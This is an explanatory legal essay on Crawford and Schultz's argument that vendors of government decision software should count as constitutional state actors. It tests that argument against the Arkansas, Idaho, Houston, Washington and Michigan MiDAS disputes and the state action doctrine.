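# Crawford and Schultz's "AI Systems as State Actors" and the constitutional liability of government AI vendors

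## The essay, its legal background and three disputes it starts from

*AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) is an essay in American constitutional law by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz. It is about who should answer in court when a government agency relies on decision-making software that a company built for it and violates someone's constitutional rights. At the time, Crawford was a research professor at New York University (NYU) and a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. She had also co-founded the AI Now Institute, an NYU centre that studies the social effects of AI. Schultz taught clinical law at NYU and led the institute's work on law and policy.

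The essay grew out of two workshops and a symposium. In June 2018 the AI Now Institute brought together scientific and technical experts and lawyers who had challenged government algorithms in court. Its partners were an NYU law centre on race and inequality and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), the institute's report on that workshop, covers three of the essay's four case studies. The fourth, a Michigan unemployment fraud case, came from a second workshop in June 2019. Crawford and Schultz discussed their argument at a symposium called "Common Law for the Age of AI", and the Columbia Law Review published the essay that November, in an issue with several other essays on AI.

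Crawford and Schultz argue that courts should treat a vendor as a state actor when its AI system directly influences government decisions, so that people can sue the vendor for violating their constitutional rights. Otherwise, they contend, no one is held accountable for the harm, because the agency says it cannot explain or repair a system it bought and the vendor escapes constitutional liability. They call this the accountability gap.

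In this discussion, a vendor is any outside body, usually a company, that designs, supplies, configures or runs an AI system for an agency. Crawford and Schultz use "AI" broadly, for any computational system that produces predictions, classifications or determinations about people, from fairly simple formulas to machine learning. They do not want to extend constitutional liability to every seller of software. They see a word processor or a web browser as a functional tool, whereas an AI vendor supplies the core logic of the decision that causes the constitutional harm.

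### Suing over a constitutional right

Most rights in the US Constitution are limits on government. The Fourteenth Amendment, for example, forbids a state to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A company that sells faulty software may owe damages under contract or tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and it may break a regulation, but it ordinarily cannot violate the Fourteenth Amendment. The usual justification is that government has more power than private parties and people have more to fear from it. Under the state action doctrine, however, the Constitution also binds a private party when its conduct can fairly be attributed to government. Courts decide this with three tests, based on public functions, state compulsion and joint participation.

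Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue to enforce these rights. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant deprived her of a federal right while acting "under color of state law", meaning with the authority of the state. A plaintiff suing a vendor therefore has to show that the vendor acted with that authority.

The defences available also depend on the remedy the plaintiff seeks. States and their agencies are generally immune from damages under Section 1983, so people who want a policy stopped usually sue the agency's director in an official capacity and ask for an injunction. An individual official sued for damages can claim qualified immunity, which applies unless the right was clearly established at the time. In practice, this often requires earlier decisions condemning very similar conduct, and there may be few of those for new technology. Qualified immunity does not block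 injunctions, and school districts and cities cannot invoke it.

Most of these disputes concern procedural due process, the right to adequate notice and a chance to contest a decision before the state takes away liberty or property. "Property" here includes welfare benefits that a person already receives and a job that the employer can end only for good cause. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh three factors to decide how much procedure the state owes: the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the current procedure together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

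Crawford and Schultz correctly observe that no vendor was a defendant in the Medicaid, teacher or juvenile cases. They write of the Medicaid suits that the state was "merely a shell to house unconstitutional activity". Whether the absence of vendors reveals a gap in the law depends on who built each tool and what the court found unlawful.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and needs help bathing and going to the bathroom. She moved to Arkansas in 2008 and joined a home-care programme under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. A nurse allotted her 56 hours of care a week, the maximum. In 2016 an assessor asked her much the same questions as before and entered the answers into a laptop, and her hours fell to 32. Neither the assessor nor the state gave her an explanation.

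The state had just adopted a method called Resource Utilization Groups. As Colin Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, the algorithm sorts about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments into categories, each with a number of care hours. InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers, designed the instrument, and a vendor implemented it for the state. According to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020), the vendor failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. The AI Now Institute report attributes part of the fault to an underlying framework that did not identify the two conditions at all, and says the software also contained coding errors.

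Outside parties therefore did make mistakes that deprived people of care, so the essay has a point. But state officials also made choices. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor and one of the instrument's designers, told Lecher that he recommends letting existing recipients keep their hours or lose them gradually, and giving staff some room to adjust the results. He said Arkansas officials did not take this advice.

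Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the cuts in two courts. In the federal case, *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), Ethel Jacobs sued the director of the state's Department of Human Services in her official capacity. The judge ruled for Jacobs on her notice claims under the Due Process Clause and the Medicaid Act and issued a permanent injunction. He rejected her claim that the agency lacked ascertainable standards.

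Crawford and Schultz rely on the state case. Seven recipients sued the agency in January 2017. They alleged that the new system had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The trial judge temporarily barred the agency from reducing their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order. In May 2018 he barred the agency from using the formula to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule properly. The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains that he did so because the public notice of the new rule had not described the change in method.

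That is a breach of state rulemaking procedure. Section 1983 covers only federal rights, so even a vendor that counted as a state actor would not have been liable on this ground, and in any case the agency publishes its own rules. The victory did not last, because the agency brought the formula back by emergency rule. The trial judge held the agency in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two in 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A replacement system then found about 30 percent of the people on the programme ineligible, although the eligibility criteria had not changed, according to *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019), the account of the second workshop.

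Idaho is a harder case for the essay. Around 2011, the money available to some adults with developmental disabilities there dropped by as much as 42 percent. When they asked why, the state refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2012, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare and two of its officials in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

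The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho describes the tool. An assessor hired by a contractor interviewed the participant and filled in an inventory of needs about six pages long. The department's software then started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments for her other answers to reach a final budget.

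The department had built this tool itself from flawed data. It started with the records of 3,512 participants and discarded about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Many of the rest had unmatched ID numbers or incomplete payment data, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. Department staff estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10 to 15 percent of participants. They knew it needed recalibrating every year but had not done so. While the department still let people request a human review of their budgets, reviewers had raised 62 percent of the budgets they examined.

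The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, in violation of due process. He gave the department 90 days to produce four plans:

- to improve the tool and test it regularly
- to define the "health and safety" standard on which appeals turned
- to find a competent helper for every participant before confirming a cut
- to let participants see the scoring booklet behind their assessments and use it in a hearing.

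Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, a private publisher, owned the copyright in the booklet, and one of its vice-presidents told the court that copying it would cause the company substantial loss. The judge weighed that loss against the risk of error and decided that the department could not keep the booklet out of hearings.

Crawford and Schultz nevertheless treat Idaho and Arkansas alike. They write that the agency had "little to no actual involvement" in designing, training, implementing or testing the system, and that private vendors "were primarily responsible for the harm". This is wrong about Idaho. Schultz's own workshop report, published two months before the essay, calls the Idaho formula "in-house". Richardson and colleagues add that the state responded to the ruling by looking for an outside firm with experience of validated formulas, because a second in-house attempt was unlikely to go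 better. The Idaho court, the only one in these disputes to hold a formula itself unconstitutional, was ruling on the work of state employees.

### Teacher scores in Houston

The Houston dispute fits the essay much better. Between 2011 and 2015 the city's school district rated many of its teachers with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, a product of the software company SAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the method in general terms. SAS compared the average growth in test scores among a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the resulting score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result of 2 or more put the teacher "well above" expectations, and a result under −2 put the teacher "well below".

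From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district added low value-added scores to its grounds for not renewing a contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

Neither the teachers nor the Houston district could check the scores, because SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them from both. The district did not audit the results. Crawford and Schultz recount that during the lawsuit, SAS at first refused to show the system to the teachers' experts. It eventually let one expert examine the system at its own office, using a company laptop and taking notes with a pad and pen. Even with this access, the expert could not reproduce the scores.

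In 2014, the teachers' union and several teachers had sued only the district. In May 2017 the judge allowed their procedural due process claim to go to trial, because teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. He did not order the district to do anything, but the district settled in October. According to the union's statement, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, it promised not to dismiss teachers over scores that they could not independently test. It also paid $237,000 in legal fees. The district had already let its contract with SAS lapse in 2016, as Loewus (2017) also reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. Crawford and Schultz write that the district settled and stopped using the software, which wrongly suggests that the ruling ended the arrangement.

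SAS, which kept its method secret, paid nothing and continued to sell it. An order against one school district cannot stop the company from selling elsewhere. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, an expert witness for the teachers, told the 2019 workshop that SAS was working with the World Bank to market the method abroad.

A simpler reason for SAS's absence from the case is that the Houston teachers did not seek damages. They wanted the district to stop using the scores against them, which it could do without SAS. Similarly, the plaintiffs in Arkansas and Idaho needed above all to have their care restored, which only the state could do. The vendor's absence matters more when people have already lost money and want someone to pay it back.

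### A juvenile sentencing in Washington, D.C.

The Washington dispute arose from sentencing in a criminal case, not from a lawsuit. A young person had pleaded guilty to robbery, partly because of a promise of probation, and had behaved perfectly while awaiting the sentence. Then an evaluator applied the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY) and reported a high risk of violence, after which probation was no longer an option.

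The juvenile court had used SAVRY since 2004, but no one challenged it until 2018. That year, public defenders objected to risk factors such as "parental criminality" and "community disorganization", which they saw as stand-ins for race. They also looked for the research behind the tool and found two studies, one about twenty years old and the other an unpublished master's thesis. Based on this evidence, the judge excluded the assessment under the *Daubert* standard for the reliability of expert evidence.

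The judge limited his ruling to the case before him. Richardson and colleagues report that he has since rotated off the court, and that his successors order the assessment over defence lawyers' objections and give it what they call appropriate weight.

Crawford and Schultz concede that SAVRY, as used in this case, was not part of an AI system. They include it because judges elsewhere use algorithmic tools for the same purpose, and because a tool's makers can still license it for later hearings after a judge excludes it from one. Later events in Washington support the second reason. But the judge ruled on the quality of the evidence and found no constitutional violation, and without a violation it does not matter whether the tool's maker is a state actor.

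## How the three state action tests apply to an AI vendor

A plaintiff who sues a vendor under Section 1983 needs to meet only one of the three tests. Whichever she uses, she has to connect the state to the particular conduct that harmed her, such as a vendor's decision to leave a diagnosis out of a formula. A government contract alone is not enough to show that connection.

### Public functions

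A private party is a state actor if it performs a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed. Very few functions qualify. The Supreme Court's examples are running elections and company towns, where a business owns the streets and buildings. Crawford and Schultz therefore rely mainly on the related idea that a private party also becomes a state actor when the state hires it to carry out the state's own constitutional duty.

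The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *West v. Atkins* (1988). Quincy West tore his Achilles tendon in a North Carolina prison. Samuel Atkins, a private doctor, ran two orthopaedic clinics a week at the state's prison hospital for about $52,000 a year. West alleged that Atkins put his leg in a series of casts but refused to schedule the surgery Atkins acknowledged he needed. State rules barred West from seeing any other doctor.

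The Court held that Atkins was a state actor. Because the state had imprisoned West, the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment required it to give him adequate medical care, and it had delegated that duty to Atkins. Atkins's part-time work under a contract didn't change this, because otherwise a state could escape its constitutional duties by contracting them out.

Crawford and Schultz compare AI vendors to Atkins. In their reading, the medical care was exclusive to the state because West could not get it elsewhere, even though there were many other doctors. Someone whose benefits depend on an agency's software cannot go elsewhere either. They conclude that the systems in all four disputes they discuss performed traditional public functions: assessing eligibility for benefits, evaluating public employees, judging how dangerous a defendant is, and investigating fraud.

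Some of these functions are not exclusive to government, however. Private employers evaluate their staff, and private insurers investigate fraud. Five months before the essay came out, the U.S. Supreme Court had taken a strict view of exclusivity in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system. Two producers made a film accusing the nonprofit of neglecting East Harlem. The nonprofit showed the film but later suspended the producers, who sued, saying it had violated their right to free speech.

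The producers lost by five votes to four. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that private bodies had run public access channels since the 1970s, so the function was not exclusive to government. The city's choice of operator did not matter either, because a government contract or licence does not turn a company into a state actor. He distinguished *West* in a footnote, on the ground that North Carolina had a constitutional obligation to treat its prisoners, while New York had no such obligation to run the channels.

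Justice Sotomayor replied in her dissent that North Carolina had no obligation to open a prison. Its duty to West arose from its own choices, just as the city's duty to respect free speech arose from opening the channels to everyone. She added that orthopaedics is not an exclusive function of the state either. In her view, a private body becomes a state actor when the government makes a choice that triggers constitutional obligations and then hires that body to meet them.

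The rule in Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) would help people suing AI vendors. A state need not offer home care, but once it does, it owes recipients due process before it cuts their hours. A vendor whose software calculates the cut and generates the notice arguably carries out part of that duty. The majority did not adopt her rule, but the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case stresses that the holding was narrow and depended on an unusual state law. *West* therefore survives, though a plaintiff who relies on it has to identify a constitutional duty that the state handed to the vendor.

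*West* can be difficult to apply to a vendor that only supplies an assessment. In *Blunt v. Harris County* (2002), a psychologist evaluated a jail guard under investigation for excessive force, and the county then fired the guard. He sued the psychologist, relying on *West*, but lost in the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals because the county had no constitutional duty to carry out psychological evaluations of its employees. The court did not publish the opinion as a precedent, but the facts are close to those in Houston, where an outside company scored teachers and the school district decided whether to keep them. The Constitution required the district to provide a fair procedure before dismissing a teacher, but it did not require the district to score teachers.

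### State compulsion

The law also treats a private decision as the state's if the state coerced it or encouraged it strongly enough, but not if the state merely approved it.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in two cases on the same day in 1982. In *Blum v. Yaretsky*, Medicaid patients challenged private nursing homes' decisions to transfer or discharge them. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*, employees challenged their dismissal from a private school for students with special needs. The state funded and regulated both institutions, yet the Court found no state action in either case, because doctors and administrators had made the decisions using their own professional judgment. *Traditionally Exclusive Limitations in the Digital Era* (Haygood, 2022) explains that the school also failed the public function test, because the state had only recently begun to provide for such students.

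When the Court later discussed these cases in *West*, it said that a private decision could qualify as state action if it rested on a "rule of decision for which the State is responsible". This leaves room for Crawford and Schultz's argument because, as they point out, governments often supply a system's data and rules. Houston's scores were based on the state's test results, and the federal government had made value-added measures a condition of grants under Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion programme. In the Medicaid disputes, state and federal regulations determined much of how the systems classified people's conditions.

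But supplying data to a company does not compel it to misuse the data. SAS itself chose the secrecy that the Houston teachers objected to. The federal grants pressured governments to adopt a type of measure, but they did not pressure SAS to conceal how its version worked.

The compulsion test would fit better if an agency had ordered the harmful feature, for example by telling a vendor to accuse claimants of fraud whenever two records disagreed. But the agency could then explain the decision and reverse it, so the test works best where the accountability gap is smallest.

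*Halleck* also shows how much control a state can exercise without meeting the test. The ACLU argued in *The Supreme Court Is Considering Whether the Government Can Dodge the First Amendment* that the nonprofit was a virtual arm of the government, because it had to broadcast videos in the order they arrived and had nothing left to decide. The majority accepted that the rules restricted the nonprofit's discretion but treated them as ordinary regulation. In any case, the producers were accusing the nonprofit of breaking those rules, which the state had not compelled it to do.

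### Joint participation

The third test applies when the state and a private party are so involved in the same conduct that it belongs to both. The U.S. Supreme Court found such "pervasive entwinement" in *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001). The association was nominally private, but most of its members were public schools, and public school officials did almost all of its work.

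In *Blum*, by contrast, the state devised the form on which doctors certified that a patient needed nursing home care, but the doctors decided what to write on it. Setting a standard did not make the state a joint participant in their decision.

Crawford and Schultz find entwinement in the Medicaid and teacher disputes, where they say agencies "worked hand in hand with private software contractors" to design, implement and, at least in theory, test the systems. This contradicts their earlier claim that the Medicaid agencies were barely involved in those tasks. It also contradicts their account of Houston, in which SAS built, trained, housed and maintained the system entirely by itself.

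Crawford and Schultz's case for an accountability gap requires an agency that does not understand its system, but their case for joint participation requires one that helped to make it. Both can be true if agency staff help to configure and test a system whose inner logic only the vendor knows. The Michigan contracts gave vendors roles of this kind, which is one reason a federal judge let the claims against them go forward. It is less clear that the Arkansas and Houston vendors had such roles.

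### Who makes the decision?

Crawford and Schultz accept that a company does not become a state actor by selling the state a hammer, or by selling a prison hospital a scalpel or an X-ray machine. They compare AI vendors to the prison doctor, who is a state actor, because the systems they have in mind take on part of an official's judgment.

The distinction is sensible, but Atkins did more than contribute to someone else's judgment. North Carolina's regulations made clinical decisions the prison doctor's "sole province". Atkins also examined the patient he was accused of harming, whereas a vendor usually writes a general formula that an agency applies to thousands of people the vendor never meets. A system that issues decisions without human review resembles Atkins in that it makes the decision itself, but a system that advises an official resembles him in neither respect.

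Crawford and Schultz are unsure how some of the tests apply to advisory systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, at sentencing. It called the assessment "merely one tool available to a court", which a judge could accept in part and reject in part. Crawford and Schultz cite this passage in conceding that the compulsion test might fit less well where a judge keeps discretion over the sentence. They are also unsure whether the makers of such tools are entwined with the state. Yet they use COMPAS as an example of a system whose provider has a similar role to Atkins. If the judge's discretion weakens the case under the compulsion test, it should weaken that comparison too.

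*NCAA v. Tarkanian* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court decision that the essay does not cite, makes the problem more serious. The NCAA, a private association that regulates college sports, had investigated the basketball programme at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, a state university. It found 38 violations of its rules, ten of them by the coach, Jerry Tarkanian, and threatened further penalties unless the university removed him. The university's vice-president doubted the evidence for the most serious charge but advised that the university could not substitute its own judgment for the NCAA's. The president then suspended Tarkanian.

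By five votes to four, the Court held that the association was not a state actor. The association, a private body, had found the facts and recommended the punishment, but the university had imposed it. The university could have kept its coach and risked the penalties, or left the association. The majority said that even if the university had no practical alternative to complying, this would not make the association a state actor.

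An official who follows a risk score despite doubting it is in much the same position as the university's president. *Tarkanian* therefore undermines the argument that a vendor becomes a state actor because officials defer to its system.

The decision does not rule out every claim against a vendor. The majority emphasised that the university and the association had been adversaries for years. A vendor, by contrast, works for the agency and shares its aims. The four dissenters pointed out that a private party can be a state actor even when an official takes the final step. They cited an earlier case in which a company had allegedly conspired with a judge to obtain an illegal injunction. The majority replied that the earlier case involved a corrupt bargain, and that nobody had suggested there was one between the university and the association. An ordinary software contract is not a corrupt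 bargain either, but it involves more cooperation than Tarkanian's case did.

The majority also drew a comparison that fits AI vendors better than the prison doctor does. Arizona's highest court had adopted rules of conduct for lawyers written by the American Bar Association, a private body. The court's enforcement of the rules was state action, but the association's drafting of them was not, because the court could still reject them and write its own. An agency can also reject a vendor's formula. But the Arizona judges could read the rules before adopting them, whereas an agency that buys a secret formula can refuse the whole product but cannot judge the particular choices inside it. Crawford and Schultz could build a stronger argument on this difference than on the influence of AI systems alone.

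In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), a dispute over a city manager's Facebook page, the Supreme Court held that an official's posts are state action only if he had actual authority to speak for the state and purported to use it. The rule applies to public officials and does not replace the three tests for private parties. If courts extended its reasoning to contractors, they would look more closely at what a contract authorised the vendor to do, and a vendor with authority only to give advice would have a better defence.

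### One tool under all three tests

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool shows how much the tests depend on the details of a case. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the tool to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. By Crawford and Schultz's account, a team from Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand created it from a statistical analysis of earlier calls. It draws on about 100 criteria in eight databases, which cover jails, psychiatric services, welfare benefits and drug treatment, and scores each case from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). Suppose that a high score leads to an investigation, the county removes a child without due process, and the parents sue the tool's makers.

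The result of the public function test depends on how the court describes the function. Removing children from their parents is a state power, but private researchers routinely make statistical forecasts. In *Halleck*, the majority used the narrow description, "operation of public access channels", and rejected the producers' broader one.

*West* may not help the parents either. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally oblige a state to protect a child from violence by a parent. Crawford and Schultz cite the case as saying that a state does owe a duty to people it holds in custody. But a child reported to a hotline is usually still at home, so when the county screens the call, it is not carrying out a constitutional duty that it could pass to the tool's makers. It owes the parents a fair procedure when it removes the child,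 but the screening score comes well before removal.

The compulsion test would require evidence of who chose the feature the parents object to. If they object to the use of welfare records, which exposes poor families to more scrutiny, the evidence would have to show that the county told the team to use those records or pressed it very hard to do so, not just that the county supplied them.

Joint participation depends on what the makers did for the county. If a company sells an identical scoring package to many counties and takes no part in how they use it, the sale is not joint conduct. The county also cannot have compelled design choices that the company made before the two dealt with each other. The parents would have only the public function test left. If the county had bought the package from a reseller, the company could also argue that it never had a contract with the county, although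 this might not be decisive. In a case about a prisoner's doctor, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire noted that courts disagree about whether *West* requires a contract with the prison.

Now suppose the company's engineers work alongside county staff for several years. Together they choose the predictors, set the score that triggers an investigation, test the results and correct defects. If the parents challenge the trigger score, they are challenging something the county and the company produced together. But the parents would still need to show this collaboration in detail. According to the LSU Law Center's *Liability of State Contractors*, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, has held that contractors' acts do not become the state's just because the contractors are performing public contracts.

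The software could be identical in both versions, but only the second company would have a serious chance of being a state actor. This is narrower than Crawford and Schultz's standard of direct influence on government decisions.

### General-purpose AI

In a footnote, Crawford and Schultz exempt general-purpose software and "even general-purpose AI" from their argument, limiting it to systems designed specifically for government work such as criminal justice or benefits. In 2019 this exemption barely narrowed their argument, because the systems in the disputes they discuss were all built for a particular kind of decision. Now a language model that nobody designed for benefits work can summarise a benefits file, recommend a decision and draft the letter. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US federal government, announced that agencies could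 have OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1 each. Section 1983 is aimed at state and local government rather than federal agencies, but states and cities can buy the same kind of product.

Suppose a state benefits office gives such a model its eligibility rules and asks it to assess applicants, and the model repeatedly misreads a medical condition. The office cannot explain the error because it did not train the model. The developer can explain it only in part, and is exempt because it built the model for general use. Crawford and Schultz set out to close this accountability gap.

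The case they cite for the exemption does not support it well. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a customer sued a private electricity company that had cut off her supply. She lost because heavy regulation and a monopoly did not make the company a state actor, and the decision did not depend on whether electricity has many uses. *West* weighs against the exemption. Orthopaedic skill is also general-purpose, yet Atkins became a state actor because of the work he did in the prison.

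There is still a good reason to protect the developer: a company that sells access to a language model may not know that a benefits office is using it to assess claims, while Atkins knew that he was treating a prisoner and chose the treatment himself. But a contractor that writes the model's instructions for the office, selects the documents it uses and tests its recommendations has a role close to that of the engineers in the second Allegheny example, even though it did not build the model. If the office's own staff do this work, as Idaho's did with their formula, the three tests provide little basis for suing anyone but the state.

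## The Michigan unemployment fraud case and other suits against vendors

Michigan's unemployment system is the fourth dispute in Crawford and Schultz's essay, and the only one in which the people harmed also sued the companies involved. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to manage benefit claims and to find and punish fraud. FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company, built MiDAS by adapting a commercial product. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, helped the agency plan the project and then managed it on site.

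### From a data mismatch to a fraud finding

David Lawson, the federal judge who heard the case, gives the clearest description of the process in *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (2020). MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter, and flagged anyone who had received both in the same quarter. But a person can work for part of a quarter, lose the job and properly claim benefits for the rest. The agency therefore asked employers to list wages week by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS divided the wages equally among the quarter's 13 weeks, a method called income spreading. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the eight when she was out of work.

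This may be what happened to Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks and had been overpaid $362 each week.

After a claimant was flagged, MiDAS sent her a questionnaire that asked only whether she had intentionally provided false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. For the second question, she had to choose from eight answers. If she chose "I needed the money", or answered that someone else had filed or reported for her, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud, even if she had denied providing false information. Michigan law made intent part of the offence, but the software could not assess it.

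Claimants who had opted for electronic messages had ten days to reply, and those who used the post had fourteen. If they missed the deadline, the system found them guilty by default. Many had little chance of replying. The electronic notice was a generic email that told people to check their online account and did not mention fraud. MiDAS also searched the previous six years of claims, so questionnaires went to people who no longer received benefits and had no reason to check their accounts. The agency kept writing to addresses even after the post office had returned its letters.

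The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of twice the overpayment, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more, plus interest of 1 percent a month. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS triggered the interception of their tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages. The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty from Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff. It collected $5,983.71 from Kristen Mendyk, who no longer lived at the address it was using.

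People were more involved in this process than the plaintiffs first alleged. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an early appeal, states that no human took part in the fraud determinations, but the plaintiffs later dropped that allegation. Staff could carry out every step except generating the questionnaire, and an examiner opened Cahoo's case. However, staff and software applied the same decision rules, which the agency called logic trees. When a claimant had not replied, the rules required an examiner, like MiDAS, to find fraud.

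### What the published figures count

Accounts of the scandal give very different numbers, partly because some count people and others count findings. The state produced a list of 67,740 people whose fraud cases had gone through MiDAS in some way, including cases that staff decided. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency could make several findings against one person, and it made three against Mendyk.

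The figure of about 22,000 refers to automated findings that the state reviewed. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, there were 22,427 of these, and more than 93 percent, or nearly 21,000, did not involve fraud. Michigan Public applies the 93 percent error rate to the larger group of 50,000, but the complaint gives that rate only for the automated findings, so it may not hold for cases that staff decided. The estimate of up to 40,000 wrongly accused claimants comes from the press. It exceeds the number of automated findings reviewed, so it must include people outside that group.

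The agency estimated that only about 14.8 percent of its fraud findings in the period might have been automated. It probably defined "automated" more narrowly than the plaintiffs did.

### The suit against the companies

Claimants first sued state officials, in *Zynda v. Arwood* (2015). The agency stopped making automated fraud findings that August, and in February 2017 it settled by agreeing to review its past findings. Its examiners overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply. Michigan also passed a law barring fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

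*Zynda* did not compensate anyone for evictions, bankruptcies or other losses, so Cahoo and other claimants filed a new suit for damages in March 2017. Because the state was immune, they sued individual agency officials, FAST, CSG and SAS. SAS, which had scored Houston's teachers, had supplied Michigan with separate fraud detection software.

In March 2018, Lawson ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan (*Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions*). The companies argued that the case could not proceed without the state, which was a party to their contracts. Accepting this argument would have blocked the plaintiffs' suit, because they could not sue the state for damages. Lawson rejected it because the plaintiffs wanted money for past harm and were not asking him to change the contracts.

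CSG and SAS also denied that they were state actors, an argument FAST did not raise at this stage. Lawson, who had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, held that the complaint and the contracts described enough joint work with the agency for the constitutional claims to continue.

He dismissed all the claims under Michigan tort law. He accepted that the companies could have foreseen harm to benefit claimants, who were "the intended target" of the software. But Michigan's negligence and product liability law did not let the plaintiffs recover for their financial losses or distress without a physical injury. Their warranty claims failed because they had neither bought nor used the software.

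This part of the ruling is good evidence for the accountability gap that Crawford and Schultz describe. Benefits software harms people financially and seldom physically, so its victims had no remedy under Michigan's ordinary product liability law. Section 1983 was their only remaining way to recover from the companies.

The officials appealed, but the companies did not. In January 2019, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, let the procedural due process claim against the officials continue and rejected the other constitutional claims (Judge Clay, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, 2019). When Crawford and Schultz published their essay ten months later, the companies' status as state actors still rested on allegations.

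### Did the companies cause the harm?

A plaintiff who shows that a vendor is a state actor must also show that the vendor caused the violation. The plaintiffs could not show this for SAS, as Lawson (2020) explained in *Opinion and Order Granting Motion by SAS Institute to Dismiss*. SAS's software belonged to a different project from MiDAS. It gave staff alerts to help them choose cases to investigate, using criteria the agency had set, and had no role in deciding cases or collecting money. It went live on June 11, 2015, after the agency had made its findings against all five plaintiffs. The plaintiffs therefore stopped pursuing SAS, and Lawson dismissed it from the case in August 2020.

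Two years earlier, he had read SAS's contract as supporting the allegation that SAS maintained the system behind the fraud findings. The contrast is a reason to be cautious about any ruling that a vendor is a state actor when the court has seen only the complaint and the contract.

FAST and CSG argued that they had not caused the harm either, because the agency made the policies. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in its December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC* that FAST configured "almost all aspects of" MiDAS and made the templates for its letters. But the agency gave FAST the logic trees, and the official in charge of the project testified that the agency alone controlled them.

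CSG had recommended income spreading and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. Some of its other advice would have protected people, but the agency did not follow it. CSG had proposed a questionnaire that clearly stated that the inquiry concerned fraud and gave the amount at stake, and it wanted examiners to review the decisions MiDAS proposed.

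Lawson wrote that advice alone might not make CSG responsible for what the agency chose to do. He kept CSG in the case because it had also managed the project from the agency's offices.

Both companies then relied on an earlier suit against a Michigan contractor, *Lucas v. Ulliance* (2016). Ulliance had a contract to tell the state when an impaired health professional might endanger the public. After receiving its reports, the state suspended several professionals' medical licences without a hearing, and they sued Ulliance under Section 1983. The court dismissed the claim because they had not alleged that Ulliance influenced the suspensions.

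Lawson, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, held in his March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that *Lucas* did not protect FAST or CSG. Ulliance had only reported facts, whereas the agency had hired CSG for its expertise and relied on it to write the request for bids. The request required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". Lawson compared CSG to the probation department in *Warner v. Orange County Department of Probation* (1996), which had recommended that a judge send a man to Alcoholics Anonymous meetings with religious content. The department was liable even though the judge made the order, because it was natural for the judge to follow its recommendation.

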